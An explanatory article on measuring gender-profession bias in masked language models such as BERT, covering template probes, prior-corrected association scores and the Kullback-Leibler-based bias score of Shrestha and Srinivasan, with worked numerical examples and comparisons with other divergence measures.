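# Measuring gender-profession bias in masked language models as divergence from a target gender distribution

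## What does it mean to say that a language model has a gender distribution for a profession?

Gender-profession bias in a language model is a tendency to connect a profession with one gender more closely than with the other. A language model assigns probabilities to words in a text, and in a sentence about a nurse it may give "she" a higher probability than "he". In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) convert such probabilities into a male share and a female share for each profession, which add up to 1. These two shares are the model's predicted gender distribution for the profession. Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as the distance between this distribution and a distribution that the researcher considers desirable.

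The meaning of a model's "gender distribution" for a profession depends on where the model's probabilities come from. The phrase can mislead because it sounds like a fact about the people who do the job.

### Training on blanks

Researchers first used the approach on masked language models, which learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The best known is Google's BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) split 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens.

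During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest of the passage. In eight cases out of ten the program replaces the chosen token with a placeholder, written [MASK]. The placeholder has no meaning of its own. It marks a position for which the model must produce a prediction. (In one case out of ten the program puts in a random token instead, and in one out of ten it leaves the original where it was. Devlin and colleagues did this because [MASK] does not occur in the texts that the model processes later, in actual use.)

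For each blank, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which add up to 1 and are positive even for absurd candidates. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that was actually in the text slightly more probable. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and the larger has 340 million. Nobody labels the text or supplies facts about nursing. If "she" appears near "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, a higher probability for "she" is the better guess, and training pushes the model towards it.

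Most chatbots instead run on autoregressive models, such as Meta's Llama, which predict each word from the words before it and have no access to what follows. In the sentence "[MASK] is a nurse", the only clue comes after the blank. A masked language model can use that clue, but an autoregressive model has to produce the first word before it sees the profession. Shrestha and Srinivasan therefore score whole sentences for Llama and for Qwen, a Chinese family of autoregressive models. They compare how badly each model predicts the complete sentence with a male word in it and with a female one. With BERT, they can take the probability directly from the blank.

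### Reading "he" and "she" at the blank

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) proposed this approach in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They gave BERT the sentence "[MASK] is a programmer" and looked up the probabilities it assigned to "he" and "she" for the masked word.

Suppose that, for the sentence "[MASK] is a nurse", the model gives "she" a probability of 0.45, "he" 0.15, and all other tokens the remaining 0.40. "She" has three quarters of the two pronouns' combined probability, so one could report a gender distribution of 25% male and 75% female. The full method uses more gendered words and more than one sentence, and it corrects for any tendency of the model to favour "he" or "she" regardless of the profession.

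Real models produce distributions much like the invented one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models online, has a description page for *bert base cased*, a version of BERT, with an example in which the blank replaces the profession instead of the gendered word. For "The woman worked as a [MASK]", the most probable word is "nurse", at 17%, followed by "waitress" at 15%, "maid" at 6%, "housekeeper" at 5% and "cook" at 3%. These five words account for about 45% of the probability, and the other tokens in the vocabulary share the rest.

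*REFINE-LM* (2024) gives a more pointed example, in which BERT receives a statement that William lives in the same city as Dorothy, followed by "[MASK] is the nurse". Nothing in the input indicates which of them is the nurse, but BERT gives "dorothy" a probability of 0.88. In another example, John and Mary are sitting in a park and the blank stands for the good driver, and BERT gives "john" a probability of 0.68. Neither figure is strong evidence on its own, because a single sentence cannot separate the effect of the profession or skill from the effect of the particular names and their order.

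An average over many sentences is more reliable than a score from a single sentence. For *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), Hossain, Haque and colleagues wrote 51 sentences with a blank for "he" or "she" and a slot for the occupation, and a similar set for "his" and "her". In two sizes of BERT, feminine words had mean scores of 0.70 to 0.80 for "nurse", "secretary" and "librarian", and masculine words had mean scores of 0.75 to 0.85 for "engineer", "programmer" and "scientist".

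### An expectation about text

These probabilities can be called the model's expectations, as long as they are understood as expectations about which word appears in a text. A share of 75% for "she" means that "she" would be the more likely word in that position in text like the training text. It does not mean that three quarters of nurses are women, or that the model contains such an estimate. The training text may well include a sentence that gives the true percentage of women in nursing, but the model does not get the probability at the blank by looking that sentence up.

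How often something appears in text can differ from how often it occurs in the world, for reasons unrelated to gender. Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive explainer from 2021, lets readers type in sentences and see how BERT fills in the blanks. When the blank is a person's year of birth, 1800, 1900 and 2000 are among the top predictions. Round numbers are more common in books and on Wikipedia, even though people are no more likely to be born in those years. Something similar could easily happen with professions. For instance, writers tend to mention what is unusual, so they may specify a nurse's gender when the nurse is a man but not when the nurse is a woman.

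Still, Google PAIR also notes that women hold a higher percentage of the jobs that BERT associates with feminine names. BERT matches changes over time less closely. When Google PAIR put a year from 1908 to 2018 in front of the sentence and tracked the gap between "he" and "she" for a range of occupations, the gap shrank by about the same amount for every job. The real changes were much less even, and some occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly male to mostly female. Google PAIR leaves open whether the cause is the training data, the size of the model or the coarseness of the probing method.

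The associations a model learns from its training text can even outweigh the gender stated in a sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model on Dutch from scratch and gave it short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). When the pronoun went against the stereotype, the model's internal representation of the profession word often did not shift to match the pronoun, and "plumber" stayed male. This result bears only indirectly on [MASK], because they examined representations rather than probabilities for a blank.

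### The measure in outline

In Shrestha and Srinivasan's procedure, the researcher lists professions and obtains the model's male and female shares for each one. The researcher also chooses a target distribution, the shares that the model ought to have. The target can be an even split for every profession or the actual shares of men and women working in each. A formula measures the distance between the predicted and target distributions, which is zero when they are the same. The model's bias score is the average of these distances over all the professions. The score therefore depends on both the model and the target. For example, a model that predicts 90% women for nursing is far from an even split but may be very close to the real workforce.

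### Why people measure it

Researchers measure this bias partly because they worry about harm, and the literature distinguishes two kinds. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual definitions. Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Stereotyping is a representational harm, and it counts as harm even if no one loses a job because of it.

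Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, apply the distinction between representational and allocational harm to professions in BERT. They argue that gender bias occurs when language use ties a profession more closely to one gender than the other and the model learns this association. They compare the model's associations with employment statistics. Where an association reflects a stereotype and doesn't match who does the work, they see representational harm, because the model makes the actual workers invisible. Allocational harm arises when a system that affects hiring uses the model's representations. In their example, a program that ranks résumés is likely to place male candidates above equally qualified women if the model does not associate female words with engineering.

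Bartl and colleagues add that the second harm can occur whether or not the association matches the actual workforce. A model with accurate statistics does not misrepresent a profession, but that accuracy does not justify relying on the association in hiring. Even if the model has the proportion of women in engineering right, that proportion should not be the starting point for judging a woman's application for an engineering post.

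They acknowledge that their approach causes another representational harm by treating gender as binary, which leaves out non-binary people. Any distribution with only a male and a female share does the same.

A number read from a blank comes fairly close to measuring stereotyped associations, but it is much further from measuring allocational harms such as lost jobs. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four that proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers justified their choice of what to study by naming unfair résumé filtering as a likely consequence of stereotypes, but did not measure that consequence. Kurita and colleagues also raise résumé filtering as a concern, but the application they tested was a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to.

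Shrestha and Srinivasan are also motivated by accuracy. They argue that a model whose output departs from reality is likely to produce misleading information, and that equal shares would be the wrong target for some purposes, such as health advice, where age and sex affect a person's risks.

### What masked language models are for now

Autoregressive models now dominate public attention and most of the research, and Hossain and colleagues describe them as increasingly replacing models like BERT. But the predictions of masked language models still matter, mainly because much language processing produces no new text. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, still recommends BERT-type models (encoders) when the input is of limited length and the output is a label, a passage taken from the input, or a score for how well a document fits a query.

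*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists several current jobs of this kind. Encoders find the documents that a chatbot consults before it answers. They also sort good text from bad in the training data for larger models, and score answers while those models are being trained. So people using an autoregressive model can also be relying on a BERT-type model without noticing. Encoders are attractive because they are cheaper to run. The two that Park and colleagues built have 150 million and 380 million parameters, while the smallest Llama model in Shrestha and Srinivasan's experiments has 3 billion. The training method still closely resembles BERT's. Park and colleagues hide 5% of the tokens in some passages and 50% in others, because they found that light masking helps with classification and heavy masking with retrieval.

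Performance is another reason. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares encoders with matching autoregressive models and concludes that masked training prepares models better for classification and retrieval, while next-word training prepares them better for generating text.

Developers usually fine-tune an encoder before using it. They add a small layer that outputs the labels they need and continue training on labelled examples. A few thousand examples are typically enough, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Standard Occupation Classifier* (2025) describes a system built on BERT that reads job advertisements and assigns each to an occupation. Such a system never fills in a blank, but it starts from the parameters that masked training produced, which include whatever links "nurse" to "she". Hugging Face warns on its page for BERT that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version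 of the model. That is a sensible default assumption, but only testing a particular classifier can show how strongly it holds for that classifier.

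## How do template sentences draw out the model's gender associations?

To obtain a gender distribution for a profession, researchers use template sentences to compare the probabilities a model assigns to male and female words. A template has one slot for a gendered word, such as "he", "she", "father" or "aunt", and one for a profession. Filling both slots produces a probe sentence, such as "she is a nurse". The researcher then hides parts of the probe sentence and records how the probability of "she" changes.

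Kurita and colleagues developed this procedure because an older kind of test gave inconsistent results on BERT. The older tests compared word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words, to check whether the numbers for "programmer" were more similar to those for male or female words. Earlier models had a single embedding for each word, but BERT computes a new one for every sentence in which the word occurs. The new procedure instead takes its measurements directly from the blanks.

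### From a blank to a score

For "he" and "programmer", the procedure has four steps:

1. Write the probe sentence, "he is a programmer".
2. Hide the gendered word, give the model "[MASK] is a programmer", and read the probability of "he" at the blank.
3. Hide the profession as well, give the model "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and read the probability of "he" at the first blank. This probability is the prior.
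4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the prior and take the natural logarithm.

The result is the association score of "he" with "programmer":

association score = ln (probability with the profession visible / prior)

The same two inputs also yield the score for "she".

Suppose that a model gives these probabilities for "nurse":

| | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in "[MASK] is a nurse" | 0.12 | 0.60 |
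| Prior, from "[MASK] is a [MASK]" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability divided by prior | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Association score | -1.20 | +1.10 |

When "nurse" becomes visible, the probability of "she" triples and the probability of "he" falls to less than a third of what it was. The logarithm puts increases and decreases on the same scale. A word whose probability triples scores +1.10, one whose probability drops to a third scores -1.10, and one whose probability stays the same scores zero.

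The score is therefore positive when the profession raises the probability of the gendered word and negative when it lowers it. Bartl and colleagues expected positive scores where the gendered word matches the majority gender in a profession, as with "she" and "nurse", and negative scores where it does not. They expected scores near zero for professions with about as many women as men.

To tell which gender the model favours, one has to compare the male and female scores, because both can be positive. "[MASK] is a [MASK]" could also begin with "it" or "this", and a visible profession makes those words less likely, which leaves more probability for both "he" and "she". Kurita and colleagues subtracted the female score from the male one and called this score difference the log probability bias score. For the nurse it is -1.20 - 1.10 = -2.30, and the minus sign means that the profession shifts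 the model towards "she". Shrestha and Srinivasan start from the same association scores but convert them into male and female shares.

### Why divide by the prior?

A model can prefer "he" to "she" before it has any information about the profession. In the example, the prior of "he" is twice that of "she". If a researcher used only the probabilities from step 2, this general preference would push the result towards "he" for every profession, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of the result came from the word "nurse". *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) calls this preference in masked language models (MLMs) an "implicit prior bias". The paper is about personality and character, but Shrestha and Srinivasan applied its scoring procedure to professions.

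"She" is five times as probable as "he" when "nurse" is visible, but only half as probable when "nurse" is hidden. The profession changes the ratio between the two words by a factor of ten, and the size of the score difference is the natural logarithm of ten, 2.30. The division removes the model's starting preference and leaves the profession's effect.

This correction has a drawback when the model's starting preference is strong. For example, if a profession changes the probability of "he" from a prior of 0.40 to 0.35 and that of "she" from 0.10 to 0.15, the scores are -0.13 for "he" and +0.41 for "she", so the profession counts as leaning female. But "he" is still more than twice as probable as "she" at the actual blank. The corrected score is better for measuring what the model associates with this profession in particular, while the uncorrected probability is better for determining which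 pronoun the model would put in the sentence. A general preference for men is also a bias, and the corrected score cannot measure it.

The baseline that the prior provides also depends on the template. Kurita and colleagues describe the prior as the likelihood of the word given the structure of the sentence and no other evidence. But "[MASK] is a [MASK]" does not restrict the second blank to professions, and the hidden word could be "genius", "Christian" or "widow". The prior is therefore not the model's average over professions, and a zero score does not mean that a profession is typical of professions in general. In "[MASK] works as a [MASK]", the second blank almost has to be a job, so the prior is closer to that average. Because the same gendered word has a different prior in each template, each probability has to be divided by the prior from its own template.

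In a second set of tests, Hossain and colleagues reversed the probe. They hid the occupation, left the gendered word visible and looked at which occupations the model predicted. They found similar biases both ways and consider the reversed version the stronger diagnostic. For a comparison with employment statistics, though, hiding the gendered word is more natural, because the statistics also start from a profession and give the percentage of women in it. The occupations a model predicts for "she", by contrast, depend partly on how common each occupation is in the training text.

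### Templates

Kurita and colleagues mostly used very simple frames, and for job titles they used only "he" and "she". Bartl and colleagues wanted more varied sentences from working life. They built the Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions, or BEC-Pro, from five templates. Shrestha and Srinivasan adapted those five and added a sixth, about starting a career. With "my sister" and "nurse" in the slots, their templates read as follows:

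| Probe sentence | Share of common sentences (BERT-base) | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| my sister is a nurse | 48% | retraining |
| my sister works as a nurse | 70% | retraining |
| my sister wants to become a nurse | 74% | retraining |
| my sister applied for the position of nurse | 86% | testing |
| my sister, the nurse had a good day at work | 98% | testing |
| my sister started a career as a nurse | 46% | testing |

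(The fifth template has a comma after the profession in BEC-Pro. Shrestha and Srinivasan print it without one.)

The middle column depends on pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how badly a masked language model predicts each word of a sentence from the others. Predictable sentences have low values. On the larger BERT, for example, Shrestha and colleagues obtained 1.8 for "She is a considerate person" and 13.8 for "She is a concerned person". Shrestha and Srinivasan count a sentence as common if its value is below 15, and the column gives the percentage of each template's sentences that are common for BERT-base, the smaller BERT.

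The measure is only a rough guide to whether a sentence sounds natural. The template about a good day at work has the highest share, although it produces "he, the nurse had a good day at work", which hardly anyone would write. Its fixed words are probably easy to predict from one another, which lowers the value for the whole sentence.

Shrestha and Srinivasan distinguished common templates from rare ones because they also retrained the models to reduce bias and wanted to test them on sentences not used in retraining. They divided the templates into two sets of three, each with two common templates and one rare one. The scores they report, both before and after retraining, come from the testing set. Those scores therefore exclude "she is a nurse", the plainest sentence and the one most explanations of the method use.

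### Gendered words

Shrestha and Srinivasan use 11 pairs of gendered words:

- he and she
- man and woman
- brother and sister
- son and daughter
- husband and wife
- boyfriend and girlfriend
- father and mother
- uncle and aunt
- dad and mom
- grandpa and grandma
- grandfather and grandmother

Nine of the 11 pairs refer to relatives or partners. In the templates these words follow "my", while "man" and "woman" follow "this", and "he" and "she" stand alone. After "my", a pronoun such as "he" is almost impossible, and the probability is spread mainly over the relatives and words such as "friend" or "boss". The probability of "father" in one sentence is therefore hard to compare with the probability of "he" in another. Dividing each by its own prior makes them more comparable.

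Bartl and colleagues took their 18 words, nine male and nine female, from an existing collection of test sentences about emotions. They left out "this girl" and "this boy" because the words refer to children, who seldom appear in sentences about work. They also note that adult women are often called girls, but "boy" is used less often for adult men, so the pair would have been uneven.

### Professions

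Both lists of professions come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the percentage of women in each detailed occupation. The two papers selected from these figures in different ways:

| | Bartl and colleagues (BEC-Pro) | Shrestha and Srinivasan |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the statistics | 2019 | 2024 |
| Male-dominated professions | 20, with 0.7-3.3% women | 90, with 0-30% women |
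| Balanced professions | 20, with 48.5-53.3% women | 45, with 45-55% women |
| Female-dominated professions | 20, with 88.3-98.7% women | 90, with 70-100% women |
| Templates | 5 | 6 |
| Gendered words | 18 | 22 |

BEC-Pro combines 5 templates, 18 gendered words and 60 professions in every possible way, which makes 5,400 probe sentences. Bartl and colleagues produced one set of this size in English and another in German.

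They chose the extremes on purpose because professions such as plumber (2.7% women) and dental hygienist (96.0%) give the clearest contrast. If a model's associations follow the workforce at all, they should do so for these professions. But such a list contains no profession with, say, 20% or 75% women. Shrestha and Srinivasan set wider limits to include professions that one gender dominates only moderately. That suits their purpose better, because they want to know whether a model has the right gender proportion, and a list of extremes can only test whether it favors the right gender.

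Even the wider list of 225 professions omits those with between 30% and 45% women, or between 55% and 70%, so an average over it covers only selected bands of the labour market. The reported scores use fewer professions still, because Shrestha and Srinivasan split the professions as well as the templates. They used 146 for retraining, 34 for choosing settings and 45 for testing. Of the 45 test professions, 18 are male-dominated, 18 female-dominated and nine balanced. Combined with three templates and 22 gendered words, they give 2,970 probe sentences.

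### Shortened job titles

Official occupation names such as "Railroad conductors and yardmasters" do not fit into ordinary sentences. Shrestha and Srinivasan put the names into lower case and the singular and reduced them to the main role, in this case "conductor". Bartl and colleagues had already done much the same, for instance changing "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper". Shorter titles are also more likely to be in BERT's vocabulary as whole words.

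Shortening a job title can change its meaning. "Conductor" can also mean someone who leads an orchestra. In BEC-Pro, "taper" stands for a group of drywall and ceiling installers, and Bartl and colleagues attribute its unusual scores to the word's more common meaning, to become narrower. "Lifeguard" stands for an official category that also includes "all other protective service workers". The figure of 49.4% women covers the whole category, but the model's score is for lifeguards alone, so any disagreement between the two may partly come from the label. This matters when the researcher compares the model with the actual workforce, but makes little difference when the target is an even split.

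### Words of several tokens

Some titles still span several tokens after shortening. BEC-Pro contains "medical records technician", and Bartl and colleagues replace each of its tokens with its own [MASK] when they compute the prior. "My son is a medical records technician" becomes "My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]". The number of masks still reveals the title's length, and the prior for a three-token title may well differ from the prior for a one-token title.

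When a gendered word consists of several tokens, Shrestha and colleagues multiply the tokens' probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the word gets 0.10. The product tends to shrink as the number of tokens grows, but the prior is a product of the same number of probabilities, so much of the effect should cancel out in the division. The issue mattered more in their study than in the later one on professions, because they used 94 pairs of gendered words, including rare ones such as "marchioness" and "househusband", which are more likely to need several tokens than "he" or "mother".

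### Other clues to gender

The probe fails if another word in the sentence reveals the gender. In "The lady is known for her empathy", hiding "lady" doesn't help if "her" is still visible. Shrestha and colleagues therefore hide such pronouns too, both in the main sentence and in the one used for the prior, and read the probability only at the first blank. None of the six profession templates contains "his" or "her", so they avoid this problem.

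The job title can also reveal gender. This is less common in English, which has few gendered titles, and the lists favour neutral ones such as "firefighter". Other languages have many more. Klein and colleagues used the same kind of template in Dutch and had to distinguish general job titles from specifically female ones with endings such as "-ster". In German, the "firefighter" in a sentence about somebody's mother becomes "Feuerwehrfrau", literally "fire brigade woman", so the model can fill in the blank correctly without relying on a stereotype.

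### Articles and determiners

Articles and determiners, such as "a", "this" and "my", are never masked. Kurita and colleagues found that ungrammatical probe sentences lead to low and erratic probabilities, and in several of their tests they used only common words that fit the template. The article must also match the profession, as in "a nurse" and "an electrician", to keep the sentence grammatical.

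The choice between "my", "your", "our", "their" and "the" is less clear-cut. In the study of personality, Shrestha and colleagues used pseudo-perplexity to pick the word that made the sentence most predictable for the model under test. When this produced an uneven pair, such as "my father" and "your mother", they added "your father" and "my mother" so that both genders appeared in the same contexts. Because the choice of word depends on the model, different models receive somewhat different sentences. Shrestha and Srinivasan's fixed rule of "my" for relatives and partners and "this" for "man" and "woman" is cruder, but it gives every model the same wording.

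## How is the gender distribution computed and compared with a target?

The templates produce many association scores for each profession. Shrestha and Srinivasan's tests produce 66, from 22 gendered words in three templates. Four formulas reduce all these scores to a single number for the model.

### From association scores to shares

In slightly simplified notation, the first formula is:

S(g, r) = Σ exp(s(a, r, t))     (1)

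- r is the profession, for instance "nurse".
- g is the gender, male or female.
- a is a gendered word of that gender, such as "he" or "father" for male.
- t is the template.
- s(a, r, t) is the association score of that word with that profession in that template.
- exp is the exponential function, which reverses the natural logarithm.
- Σ is a sum, here over all the templates and all the gendered words of gender g.

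Exponentiating an association score gives back the ratio of the word's probability to its prior, so S(g, r) is the sum of these ratios for all words of one gender. For the nurse in the earlier example, the scores of -1.20 for "he" and +1.10 for "she" become the ratios 0.30 and 3.00 again.

The second formula divides each gender's sum by the total for both:

p(g, r) = S(g, r) / (S(male, r) + S(female, r))     (2)

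Here p(g, r) is the predicted share of gender g in profession r. With one template and only the words "he" and "she", the male share for "nurse" is 0.30 / 3.30, or 9%, and the female share is 3.00 / 3.30, or 91%.

When the ratios of many words are added up, a word that becomes much more probable affects the result more than one that becomes much less probable, because a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. For example, suppose that in a single template a profession leaves 21 of the 22 gendered words exactly as probable as before, so that each has a ratio of 1, while "grandma" goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.0012, a ratio of 12. The female sum is then 22 and the male sum 11, so the profession is scored as 67% female because of one word that is still very improbable. If the probability of "grandma" had instead fallen to a twelfth of its prior, the female share would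 have dropped only from 50% to 48%.

Formula 1 also gives more influence to templates with larger ratios. If "he" and "she" both have a ratio of 1 in one template, and ratios of 2 and 6 in another, the male shares are 50% and 25%. Those average 37.5%, but formula 1 adds the ratios across templates first, which gives 3 / 10, or 30%.

In their study of personality, Shrestha and colleagues had argued against treating all templates as equal. They weighted each sentence by the inverse of its pseudo-perplexity, so a sentence with a value of 1.8 counted almost eight times as much as one with 13.8. Their statistical model also treated differences between templates, and between the words for traits, as random variation. Formula 1 has neither feature. Its effective weights depend on how strongly each template's probabilities change with the profession, which has no obvious connection with how natural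 the sentences are.

### From shares to a divergence

The third formula compares the predicted distribution with the target distribution:

D(r) = ½ Σ q(g, r) × ln(q(g, r) / p(g, r))     (3)

Here q(g, r) is the target share of gender g in profession r, and the sum runs over the two genders. Shrestha and Srinivasan call the target distribution "true", even when it is an even split that isn't meant to describe the actual profession. Apart from the factor of one half, the formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

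For each gender, the fraction inside the logarithm is the target share divided by the model's share. Its logarithm is positive when the model's share is below the target and negative when it is above. If we drew many nurses at random from the target distribution and took the logarithm for each nurse's gender, the average would be the sum in the formula.

For the equal target, the calculation looks like this:

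| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Target share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted share | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Target share divided by predicted share | 5.50 | 0.55 |
| Natural logarithm | +1.705 | -0.598 |
| Logarithm times target share | +0.852 | -0.299 |

The last row adds up to 0.553, and half of that is 0.277.

If the target is instead a workforce in which 12% of nurses are men, the two terms are +0.033 for men and -0.029 for women, and the divergence is half their sum, 0.002. This is more than a hundred times smaller than before, although the model's predictions are the same.

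### The factor of one half

Shrestha and Srinivasan's formula includes a factor of one half that textbook definitions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence do not, so their values are half as large as the textbook ones. A reader has to double them before comparing them with divergences from other papers. The factor does not change which of two models scores better, or the percentage by which retraining reduces a score.

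Shrestha and Srinivasan describe the halving as an average over the male and female terms. They write that the model's errors for men and women differ, and that the average gives "a balanced combined effect". But the average is just half the sum, so it cannot balance the genders any better than the sum does. In a preliminary test with 60 professions, they found that training converged similarly with and without the halving.

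The factor of one half may instead come from PyTorch, the machine learning library that Shrestha and Srinivasan used. By default, its function for the Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up all the terms and divides by their number. With two genders, each profession has two terms, which produces the factor of one half. PyTorch's documentation warns that this default "doesn't return the true KL divergence value" and recommends a setting that divides by the number of distributions instead.

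### From professions to a bias score

The fourth formula is an ordinary average:

bias score = (1 / N) × Σ D(r)     (4)

The sum runs over all N professions. Shrestha and Srinivasan call a model unbiased if its score is close to zero, but they do not set a threshold.

Every profession on the list has the same weight, however many people work in it, although the list includes only occupations with at least 50,000 workers in the United States. The mix of professions matters more, because a list with more balanced professions could give the same model a quite different score. In the test set, male-dominated professions contribute 40% of the weight, female-dominated professions 40% and balanced professions 20%. The averages for these three groups, which Shrestha and Srinivasan also report, are more informative than the overall score.

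### What counts as a large divergence?

The numbers are hard to interpret without some reference points. For the equal target, formula 3 gives these values:

| Predicted shares of the two genders | Divergence from the equal target |
|---|---|
| 50-50 | 0 |
| 60-40 | 0.010 |
| 70-30 | 0.044 |
| 80-20 | 0.112 |
| 90-10 | 0.255 |
| 99-1 | 0.807 |

The divergence is roughly the square of the deviation when the distribution is close to an even split. A share that is 10 percentage points off has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that is 20 points off has a divergence of about 0.04. A score can therefore look negligible when the distribution is noticeably uneven. For example, a divergence of 0.03 from the equal target corresponds to a split of about 67-33.

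Further from the target, the divergence grows faster than the square of the gap, so a few extreme professions can dominate the average. If a model predicts 60-40 for 40 professions and 99-1 for the other five, its bias score is 0.099, and those five account for more than 90% of it. A second model that predicts about 79-21 for all 45 professions behaves very differently but has nearly the same score.

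### Properties of the divergence

The divergence is never negative. A single term can be negative, like the one for women in the nurse example, but the positive term always outweighs it unless the two distributions are equal. QuantEcon's online lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* includes this in its definition of a statistical divergence, which must lie between zero and infinity and be zero only if the distributions are the same.

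The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show in which direction a prediction differs from the target. With the equal target, a prediction of 70% men has the same divergence as a prediction of 70% women. One model might predict 70% men for every profession, from plumber to dental hygienist. Another might predict 70% men for plumbers and 70% women for dental hygienists. Both have a bias score of 0.044, but only the second follows the usual stereotypes. With the workforce target for nursing of 12% men, a model that exaggerates the female majority by predicting 5% men has a divergence of 0.019, and one that understates it by predicting 23% men has a divergence of 0.020. The researcher has to check the predicted shares to tell these cases apart. An advantage of averaging divergences is that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel each other out, as they could if the researcher averaged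 the shares.

The divergence is also asymmetric, meaning it changes if the target and the prediction are swapped, so it isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense. If the target is 50-50 and the model predicts 90-10, the divergence is 0.255. If the target is 90-10 and the model predicts 50-50, it is 0.184. Shrestha and Srinivasan use the target shares as the weights, which is the usual choice when one distribution is the standard for the other. The order is easy to get wrong because PyTorch's function takes the model's output first and the target second, the reverse of mathematical notation.

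The weighting has its strongest effect when the model assigns almost no probability to a gender that the target includes. Fuge (2025), in *Measuring Distribution Distances*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that this version of the divergence heavily penalises a model for assigning little probability where the target has a lot, even if it puts too much elsewhere. If the target for a profession is 90% women, a prediction of 99% women has a divergence of 0.072, and a prediction of 99.9% has 0.183. The two predictions differ by less than one percentage point, but the second gives men a tenth of the probability, and the logarithm depends on that ratio. At exactly 100% women the divergence would be infinite. This does not happen with BERT, because softmax gives every word a positive probability, but the divergence still has no upper limit. If the weights were the model's shares instead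 of the target's, the prediction of 99.9% would score only 0.050.

A steep penalty near zero seems appropriate for representational harm, where the concern is that a group becomes invisible. On some views, a model that gives male nurses almost no probability makes a worse mistake than one that merely gets their share wrong. But Shrestha and Srinivasan do not give this justification, and the steepness also makes the score sensitive to small errors in very small probabilities.

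### Two other measures

The simplest alternative is the total variation distance, which for two genders is the difference between the predicted and target shares of either one. In the nurse example, the model predicts about 9% men, so the distance is 0.409 (about 41 percentage points) from the equal target and 0.029 (about 3 points) from a target based on a workforce that is 12% men.

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) adopts Shrestha and Srinivasan's idea of bias as a deviation from a target distribution and, like them, uses both an even split and workforce statistics as targets. But it has autoregressive models write 100 responses about each occupation and counts the men and women in them. It reports the mean absolute error, which for two genders is identical to the total variation distance, although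 it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence for part of the retraining.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, that of the target distribution and that of the predicted distribution, each measured from the average of the two distributions. It is symmetric and, as Fuge notes, lies between 0 and the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693.

Three cases show where the measures disagree:

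| Target share of women | Predicted share of women | Divergence (formula 3) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.255 | 0.400 | 0.102 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.184 | 0.400 | 0.102 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.183 | 0.099 | 0.033 |

For a profession with 90% women, a model that predicts an even split is about as far from the target under formula 3 as one that predicts 99.9% women. The even split is four times as far from the target as the 99.9% prediction under total variation, and three times as far under Jensen-Shannon. The choice of formula can therefore decide which of two models appears more biased. Total variation is the easiest to understand, and reporting it next to the divergence would take little extra work.

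### The always-even model

A useful baseline is an imaginary model that predicts 50-50 for every profession, the always-even model. On the equal target, its bias score is 0. On a workforce target its score depends on how uneven the professions are:

| Workforce target | Divergence of the always-even model |
|---|---|
| 55-45 | 0.003 |
| 70-30 | 0.041 |
| 80-20 | 0.096 |
| 90-10 | 0.184 |
| 100-0 | 0.347 |

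The always-even model contains no information about who does which job, so a model must at least beat its score to support a claim that it reflects the workforce. For professions that are 90% male, the always-even model has a divergence of 0.184, so a real model with a divergence of 0.15 does only slightly better than one that treats all professions alike. A model can score worse than 0.184 either by getting the majority gender wrong or by overestimating the majority's share. For example, a prediction of 40% men would score 0.275, and a prediction of 99.99% men would also score above 0.184.

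The baseline also shows why averages for different groups of professions are not directly comparable. In Shrestha and Srinivasan's balanced group, where women make up 45% to 55% of workers, the always-even model never scores above 0.003. In the male-dominated group, where women make up at most 30% of workers, it scores between 0.041 and 0.347. A divergence of 0.03 would therefore be good for a male-dominated profession but poor for a balanced one.

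Autoregressive models can end up close to this baseline because of how the shares are computed. For these models, the score in formula 1 is the negative of the loss (the prediction error for the whole sentence), because a higher loss means a weaker association. Shrestha and Srinivasan do not divide this score by a prior.

If the loss is an average per token, as is common, this procedure dilutes the effect of the gendered word. Suppose a model makes "my sister works as a nurse" ten times as probable as "my brother works as a nurse", and each sentence has six tokens. Without averaging, the male and female shares would be 9% and 91%. Averaging over six tokens reduces the ratio from ten to its sixth root, about 1.47, which gives shares of 41% and 59%. The divergence from the equal target drops from 0.277 to 0.009. Shrestha and Srinivasan do not state explicitly that they average, but they describe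 the loss as reflecting perplexity, which is based on a per-token average.

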